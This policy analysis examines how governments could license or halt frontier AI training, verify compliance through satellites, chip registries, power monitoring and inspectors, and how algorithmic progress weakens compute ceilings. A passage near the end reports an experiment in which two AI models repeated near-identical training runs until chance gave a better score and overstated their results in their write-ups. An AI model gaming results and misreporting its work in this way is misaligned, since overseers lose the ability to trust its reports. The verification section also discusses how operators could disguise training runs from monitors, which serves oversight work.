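A cap of this kind would probably be challenged in court, because the largest data centers are in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere. But that law applied to sales in California, and limiting calculations in Tennessee would be a bolder claim of state power. California could answer that it was regulating decisions made at company headquarters in San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

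State powers also depend on Congress not overriding them. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. The talks behind that draft had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

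None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto anything they pass. Becker's bill belongs to California's new two-year session, so it will not lapse in January.

### How a training licence would work

A licensing system would require a developer to get the government's agreement before starting a training run, whereas an emergency order leaves the government to notice a danger, act on it and defend its decision while the run continues. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early case for licensing. It proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a way to enforce both, possibly by requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely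 and perhaps another to develop one. It cited aviation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already require companies to get permission first, and said licences were justified only for the riskiest AI work.

The three federal bills contain many of the parts needed for a full training licence, but none of them includes one. Suppose a developer wants to use 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 320,000 H100-equivalents 90 days. Under such a licence, it would have to apply before the run began, because the largest sites could pass a lower threshold within days. The application would include the planned number of operations, the site, the dates and the people with access to the weights.

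Evidence would be the hardest part, because the model would not exist yet. The developer could submit test results from its previous model, forecasts based on small trial runs, and its plans for security and containment. An outside body could check these. Under the July FRONTIER text, the government would license "independent verification organizations" with access to a developer's unredacted records.

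Since nobody can reliably forecast a model's abilities, the regulator would probably approve the run in stages. The licence might cap total operations, restrict the run to one site and require the system to stay off the internet. It might also make the developer stop after each doubling of compute, test the partly trained model and get permission to continue. The SAFE draft's bounds on growth could serve as licence conditions.

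Inspectors would then compare the work done with the licence. If 320,000 chips had run for 130 days instead of 90, the developer had either exceeded the licence by nearly half or used the chips for something else. Becker's monthly reports would supply some of these figures, and the resident evaluators in the SAFE draft could investigate anything unusual.

The regulator would also need grounds to revoke the licence. Under the July FRONTIER text, officials must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's plan was misleading, if the verifier seriously departs from the plan or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Similar grounds could apply to developers. In an emergency, the regulator would suspend the run before holding a hearing. It would also have to decide what happens to the half-trained weights. Deleting them could destroy work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a developer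 that kept them could use them internally. Locked storage under outside supervision seems the most likely compromise.

Licensing would make a halt after a disaster much simpler. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted no new operating licences for most of a year, while most existing reactors kept running. An AI regulator could likewise stop approving training runs and leave existing models in service, without having to prove any particular run dangerous. But the nuclear regulator could withhold licences only because reactors had needed them for decades before the accident.

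### Objections to licensing

A common worry is that licensing would favor big companies. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated it in 2023, and several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at leading developers. A company with a large legal department can also handle an application more easily than a new rival can. A high threshold addresses much of this worry. In the July FRONTIER text, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI, which exempts almost every start-up from those duties.

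Even with a threshold, companies can still shape the standards. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, and that critics accused it of letting companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked that the government, rather than companies, set binding standards. Officials could also limit companies' influence by doing the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new market of private assessors.

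Vague definitions are another problem. The July FRONTIER text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives the Secretary wide discretion. Small changes of wording can also matter. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York count only deaths and damage from a single incident, while the June federal draft had no such condition. Supporters reply that precise rules would soon become outdated. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", said Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Vagueness is less of a problem in a licence, where officials and the developer can settle the details before the run, than in a ban that carries criminal penalties.

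Delay is the most serious objection, and it affects both sides. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase eightfold during the SAFE draft's 18-month wait. Even after that, the Institute for Security and Technology argues, a duty to get models assessed will work only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If training required a licence, a shortage of staff and tools would also hold up harmless runs. A deadline would help, but the law would have to specify what happens when officials miss it. If runs were then approved automatically, a dangerous one could go ahead whenever the agency was busy. An underfunded agency could stop the industry by accident if a missed deadline meant refusal instead.

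## Could inspectors tell that training had stopped?

Inspectors could easily confirm that a known data center had stopped training if its owner switched the chips off. If the chips were still running models for customers, the evidence would be much weaker, because the best tools for distinguishing training from inference are still prototypes. Inspectors would also need some assurance that nobody was training at an unknown site.

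*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking known sites and finding hidden ones as separate tasks, and points out that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Its aim is to find methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. A government checking a few companies on its own territory could use less demanding methods, because it can question staff, demand records and prosecute people who lie.

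The main methods, from the least intrusive to the most, are:

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centers are, and roughly how large | Analysts' time | In use |
| Sales records and chip registries | Who owns the chips | Tracing chips already sold | Sales records exist; a full registry is a proposal |
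| Cloud customer records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Small, since providers already keep them | In use for billing |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is | Perhaps $1 million for a software system | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a known cluster is probably training | From one meter per site to one sensor per chip | Simulations, prototypes and designs |
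| Resident inspectors | Whether equipment and records match what the owner declared | Staff, and access to company secrets | Possible now |
| Disconnecting the chips | That known chips are computing nothing | All the benefits of using them | Possible now |

### Satellite images and power records

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how Epoch's analysts estimate a site's power by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, then check the estimate against building permits and company statements.

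Smaller training sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have any. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

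The evidence that satellites can detect data centers as small as 10 megawatts is thin and comes from one open study. Its automated classifier found every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Electricity records can also help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified.

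Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the compute ceiling. A site with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so satellites should find most sites that could do it faster. The same chips would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and 1,000 chips would exceed it in a month, so inspectors could not rely on satellites to enforce that ceiling.

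Even a perfect map of data centers would not show which of them were still training.

### Sales records and chip registries

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. In 90 days, a million H100s could complete about 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, but only if their owners had gathered them into large clusters.

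A registry would go further and record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari rates registries as a near-term measure, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Officials would depend on owners' declarations and old invoices to register chips already in use.

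Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of registered chips instead of visiting every one. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random and found all of them in their registered locations, they could be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the registered chips were missing. But 1 percent of the world's chips would be enough for several frontier runs. A sample of 3,000 with none missing would lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or 20,000 chips, which is close to the number needed for one 10^26 run. Checking 3,000 chips is a modest amount of work for that assurance, but it would not detect chips that nobody registered.

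### Cloud customer records

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network connections, for billing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A provider could warn the regulator when a customer has used, say, a tenth of that, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Ansari rates these records as usable today, and checks on customers' identities as near-term. The records would be most useful for inspecting OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware, because a separate company would hold the evidence. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train largely on their own machines, so inspectors would be relying on those companies' own records. Regulators would also have to combine records from several providers, since no single provider sees everything a customer does.

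A customer's use of millions of chip-hours is mainly a reason for inspectors to ask questions. It does not prove that the customer was training a model, because heavy inference also uses that many.

### Chips that report their location

Servers in known places can verify roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that supports making location checks standard, reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on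 H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security features on advanced chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that these may include periodic location checks and that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

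Security is a more serious objection to built-in location checks than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the bill does not require anything that could disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

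That clause reassures buyers but makes the bill less useful for a halt. Barnett wants future chips to work only if they can securely prove where they are, since an owner could otherwise turn the feature off. The bill also covers exports, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In November, senators were considering adding this bill and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Congress was still putting the defence bill together in early December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

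### Telling training from inference

If a halt allowed existing models to keep running, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference, the running of finished models. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such regular cycle because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

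*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for this rhythm with a single meter on a data center's power supply. The meter only has to take two readings a second, and inspectors do not have to trust the company with it. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise. It also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute observations of permitted work, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so inspectors would have to judge a longer record.

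Disguising a training run made it harder to detect, but a full day of power readings was still enough to detect at least 87 percent of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, the most effective disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. These results are encouraging for such a cheap device, but the readings came from a mathematical model rather than a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

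Sensors closer to the chips give a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of an H200 chip and compared the readings with recordings of permitted work. The system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short periods that contained prohibited training. But the system needs a clean recording of the permitted work, and the test used only one chip and a very small model. Kimpson and colleagues also describe a detector that reads the chip's activity counters. It identified training with 98 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the hardest workloads were disguised.

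Putting a sensor on every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues treat this kind of monitoring as a supplement to stronger methods, because it cannot show which model a company is training or on what data. This limitation would matter less during a short ban on all training at large sites, when inspectors would only need to know whether any training was happening.

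Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell even whether training is happening, because much of its compute goes into inference. If inference took 80 percent of the compute, for example, that share would look much like serving customers, even though its purpose was to produce a stronger model. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge.

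A better test would be whether the weights had changed. Inspectors could keep a sealed copy of an approved model, pick some of the company's recorded requests at random and rerun them with that copy on a trusted computer. If the company had trained its model further, the recorded answers would eventually stop matching the new ones. Baker and colleagues discuss such reruns for both training and inference. The reruns would need secure computers that both sides trusted, and a way to deal with the small differences that can appear when the same model runs twice.

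Inspectors would also need to know that the company had given them a complete record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a design, that would log a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with the company's account. Chips could instead keep their own signed logs, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features would withstand a determined state. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

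A more intrusive option, considered in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is to run automated filters over every prompt and output to find forbidden research. This would give high confidence only if nearly all the relevant chips were monitored, because inference needs so few of them. It would also expose many private conversations to government filters, which would be hard to justify if the halt covered only training.

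Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, an option Scher and colleagues list. Large training runs normally exchange far more data between chips than inference does, so the chips could still run models for customers but would be poor at training. Ordinary network equipment could impose some of these limits, but chips with built-in limits are still speculative.

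### Training spread over distant sites

Limits on connections are becoming less effective because developers have learned to train with much less communication. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The connections between sites can therefore be much slower than those inside a data center.

Start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes, as Ansari notes. It was trained on about a trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Frontier developers are working on the same problem at larger scales. Barnett cites two papers they published in 2026 on a method called DiLoCo, one on how well it scales and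 one on keeping a run going when parts of the system fail.

It is still unclear whether low-communication training can produce models as good as the best ones trained in one place. If it can, rules based on cluster size will become weaker. Regulators could then also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, register smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, but each of these measures would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sales records and whistleblowers would remain useful, because a large run still needs many chips and usually many people, wherever they are.

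### Resident inspectors

Governments could send inspectors into data centers without waiting for new technology. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who work at the plants they oversee. They could compare serial numbers with a registry, check seals and meters, read job records and talk to engineers. Keeping two inspectors at each of the 100 or so largest sites around the clock would take roughly 1,000 people, allowing five for each post. That is a small expense compared with a data center that cost tens of billions of dollars.

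Giving inspectors access is the harder problem, because they might see weights, code or customers' data worth stealing. Companies would want strict limits on what inspectors could take away, and the host government would worry about spying or sabotage if the inspectors came from a rival state. Inspectors would also still need the records and sensors, because they cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it.

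Employees may be the best source of information in the first weeks of a halt. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. The last three rely mainly on people and would need relatively little preparation. Determined violators could probably get around the first three until the technology improves. A frontier run would be difficult to keep secret because so many people work on each model. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But companies are automating more of their research, so fewer people may know about each run in future.

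### Disconnecting the chips

Switching chips off under observation is the surest check. A chip without power cannot train anything, so inspectors need not interpret a signal or trust the company's software. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other monitoring fails, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors could then watch the meter and seal the connections, but this would not rule out training on chips they had not found.

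It is also the most expensive check because it stops inference as well as training. Barnett calls it a last resort for states that do not trust other monitoring, and notes that it would remove the economic benefit of using existing models. Hospitals, companies and government offices that relied on those models would all lose them at once.

Leaving the equipment idle would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, the hardware in a site the size of Colossus 2 costs about $37 billion. If it stays useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $26 million, before counting lost sales. A government might accept that loss for a week after a disaster, while inspectors searched records and interviewed staff, but it would face heavy pressure to let the machines restart.

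To limit the cost, the draft treaty requires a shutdown only where inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. With the monitoring tools available in late 2026, most large clusters could still have to shut down.

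## How fast do better methods lower the compute needed?

Better methods cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or in about thirteen months at the fastest. A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective at the same rate, unless the halt also slowed research into better methods.

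### Measuring progress in methods

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. It includes better network designs, cleaner training data and better ways of adjusting the weights. Researchers can measure it by comparing the compute used to train an older and a newer model that perform equally well. If the older model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the newer one, two years later, took 10^23, the compute needed fell by a factor of nine in two years, or a factor of three per year.

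Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually fit a curve through many models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation recorded how well a model predicted text from WikiText or the Penn Treebank, two standard text collections. The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The team fitted formulas that separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of larger models and more data.

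"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, which analysts usually round to three. The ends of the interval correspond to factors of 1.8 and 5.3. Better methods still contributed less to the overall improvement than the growth in compute did.

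### Why the estimates differ so much

The range of 3 to 60 comes from *The Closing Window*, where Barnett cites Ho and colleagues and two later estimates. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate includes.

An estimate based on loss covers only pre-training, so it misses any later gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training losses were roughly the same. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An estimate based on capability scores would count that gain as progress in methods.

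The estimates near the top of the range also cover a different group of developers. They measure the least compute anyone needed to match a score that a leading model had already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, because the follower knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on text that the leader's model generated. A follower can also tune a model to do well on the benchmark without making it equally capable at other tasks, so sixtyfold is probably too high as a measure of real ability. But a government enforcing a ceiling still has to worry about followers, because one could reproduce a forbidden model with a permitted amount of compute.

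AI companies have better data than outsiders and mostly keep it private. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside these companies. Davidson guesses that the companies calculate this figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, then dividing by the compute this year's model used.

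A controlled experiment gave a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. It would be risky to assume that the frontier moves this slowly, because the models were tiny by current standards, the tests were fairly easy, and the experiment left out companies' secret methods.

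### What happens to a fixed ceiling

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

years = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g)

For a fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, the numerator is ln(100), or about 4.6. The table shows the results for three values of g, and how much a regulator would have to lower a compute ceiling each month to keep it at the same level of capability.

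| Yearly factor (g) | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 | Monthly cut needed in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 29% |

If the compute needed fell a hundredfold, smaller groups could break the rule. At the speed assumed earlier, a 90-day run would need only 320 chips, too few to find by satellite, instead of 32,000. The computing time would cost about $700,000 instead of $70 million.

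Lowering the compute ceiling would keep the most dangerous models illegal, but each cut would also ban models that had been legal the month before and force inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Estimates of how fast methods improve (g) differ by more than a factor of ten, so a schedule of cuts fixed in advance would soon be too strict or too loose.

A ceiling on compute can still delay progress even as better methods weaken it. The compute used for leading models has been growing about fourfold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined gain equals a twelvefold increase in compute. A fixed ceiling removes the fourfold growth and leaves the threefold improvement. On the logarithmic scale researchers usually use to plot these gains, progress slows by a little over half. If methods improve tenfold a year, it slows by 38 percent, and if they improve sixtyfold, by only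 25 percent.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would not weaken as pre-training methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by pre-training loss and base shared safety standards on it. Companies would stop at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. A stronger pre-trained model would have a lower loss whatever method produced it, so a developer could not use a better method to build one and stay within the limit.

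Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful but sees drawbacks in limiting it. He points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so developers held back in pre-training would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning. Comparing companies would also be hard, because the score depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss is also harder for a government to check, since an inspector can count chips from outside a company but needs the company's help to measure a loss.

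### Whether small groups gain as much

Many methods don't save the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, though the erosion formula assumes they do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement in methods over ten years with the gain in a run of only 10^16 FLOP. That gain might be just 20-fold, less than the paper's 32-fold figure for hardware improvement over the same decade. At 20-fold a decade, methods improve by a factor of only 1.35 a year, and a hundredfold fall in the compute needed takes about fifteen years.

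This is reassuring about hobbyists, but much less so about anyone with a few hundred chips. A single H100 could do 10^16 operations in under a minute. The same researchers use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as their figure for a 2023 compute budget, and the large gains do appear at that scale. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow runs almost eighty times bigger, so a developer working just below it would be well inside the range where the methods of the past decade give large gains.

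They also found that progress came in jumps. At the 2023 budget, 72 percent of the measured gain (again on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM network design with the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time, whereas a Transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once. Most of the remaining gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. An average such as threefold a year therefore includes long periods with little progress. A ceiling might work better than expected for several years and then fail quickly after one discovery.

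Davidson considers what happens to methods of this kind when compute stops growing. Davidson is asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed stock of chips, but a ceiling would create much the same condition for training. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers who can't make the larger run never get most of the benefit. Davidson still expects the overall effect to be modest, because companies probably compare models only months or a year apart, and their compute does not grow enormously in that time. In another invented example, efficiency grows about 3 times a year when compute is growing and 2.5 times when it is fixed. At those rates, the compute needed would take five years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, instead of 4.2.

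Better data may help small developers more than better network designs do. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection of text because they have so little capacity. The main purpose of work on network designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down as developers added parameters and chips. A ceiling on compute would make much of that work pointless, but well-filtered text would keep its value, and anyone can download some of the best collections.

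### How much compute the research needs

If researchers need large training runs to discover better methods, a halt that limits compute might also slow the discovery of methods that would let developers do more within the limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating from the original papers how much compute it took to develop each one.

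Some of the most important work took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The draft treaty would allow a single run to use 250 times that much compute without approval. Other innovations needed many chips but very little running time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model.

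Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. About half would have needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s, half the number at which the draft treaty would require owners to register a cluster, would also have allowed about half. The study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

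That conclusion may not last, because research is using more computation. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled. If this continues, the median innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap at that level would then hinder about half of the computation-heavy work.

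The study could also understate or overstate the compute needed to develop better methods. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, which can use far more compute than the successful one. They also show only the first test of an idea, and proving that it works in a much larger model may come later and take much more compute. The catalogue leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything done after pre-training. On the other hand, the researchers in the sample had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

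The wording of the government's order would strongly affect how much a halt slowed research. A ceiling on the compute used in each training run would leave most experiments legal and may free chips for more of them. Cancelling a single run of 10^27 FLOP would release enough compute for 10,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, so its researchers would still have plenty of work under a ceiling. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees this as a weakness of limits on pre-training, since developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

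The best argument that a ceiling would slow research is that developers use frontier runs to learn which methods work. If the most valuable methods pay off only at large scale, companies limited to smaller runs would not know which promising ideas to trust. They could still test methods up to the ceiling, though, and a rival trying to build a dangerous model just below it would need only those results.

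Limits on hardware would do more to slow the search for better methods. If the government disconnected the large clusters, or capped how many chips each research group could use, many experiments would stop along with the large training runs. But companies also use the same chips to serve customers, and, by Barnett's count, researchers could still have made about half of the past innovations even under a very tight hardware cap.

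### When AI does the research

All of these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes how AI agents now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge most of the results. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. The institute warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

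The most striking evidence of a speed-up comes from OpenAI's data. Pachocki published the pre-training loss of 13 models on a fixed set of the company's code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

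This does not mean that methods improved seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a bigger model, and the chart does not separate the two causes. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the earlier trend was unusually flat. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at about the same time. This seems at least as plausible as a sudden contribution from AI systems doing research. If it is right, the break in the trend was partly a one-off.

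The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Broader measures of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

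METR also assessed progress inside Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

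In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have had a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount a year earlier, in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training and AI agents were still too weak to help much.

If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress in methods, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because each year would bring two years of progress at the old pace. The compute needed would then fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because METR's figure covers capability as a whole, including the effect of more compute.

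So far, AI seems much better at speeding up researchers than at replacing them. Epoch AI tested this by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new post-training technique without help that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that technique.

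GPT-5.6 Sol reached at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after the team accounted for the extra time its technique took. The technique also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that probably remembered the human paper did better but still did not match the human method.

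The experiment covered one task, in post-training rather than the pre-training methods behind most estimates of g. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a human expert picks the ideas and AI agents do the work. But it used little compute. If the chips were H100s running at the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 hours is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the draft treaty would allow for a single run without approval. A future model that was good at this kind of work could do a lot of it during a halt without exceeding a compute ceiling.

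### Restricting the research itself

The faster methods improve, the sooner governments would need the limits on research that Barnett expects. In six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate in the range and by a factor of nearly 8 at the fastest. During a short emergency halt, a government could probably accept the smaller fall by setting the ceiling a little lower at the start, but it could not ignore the larger one.

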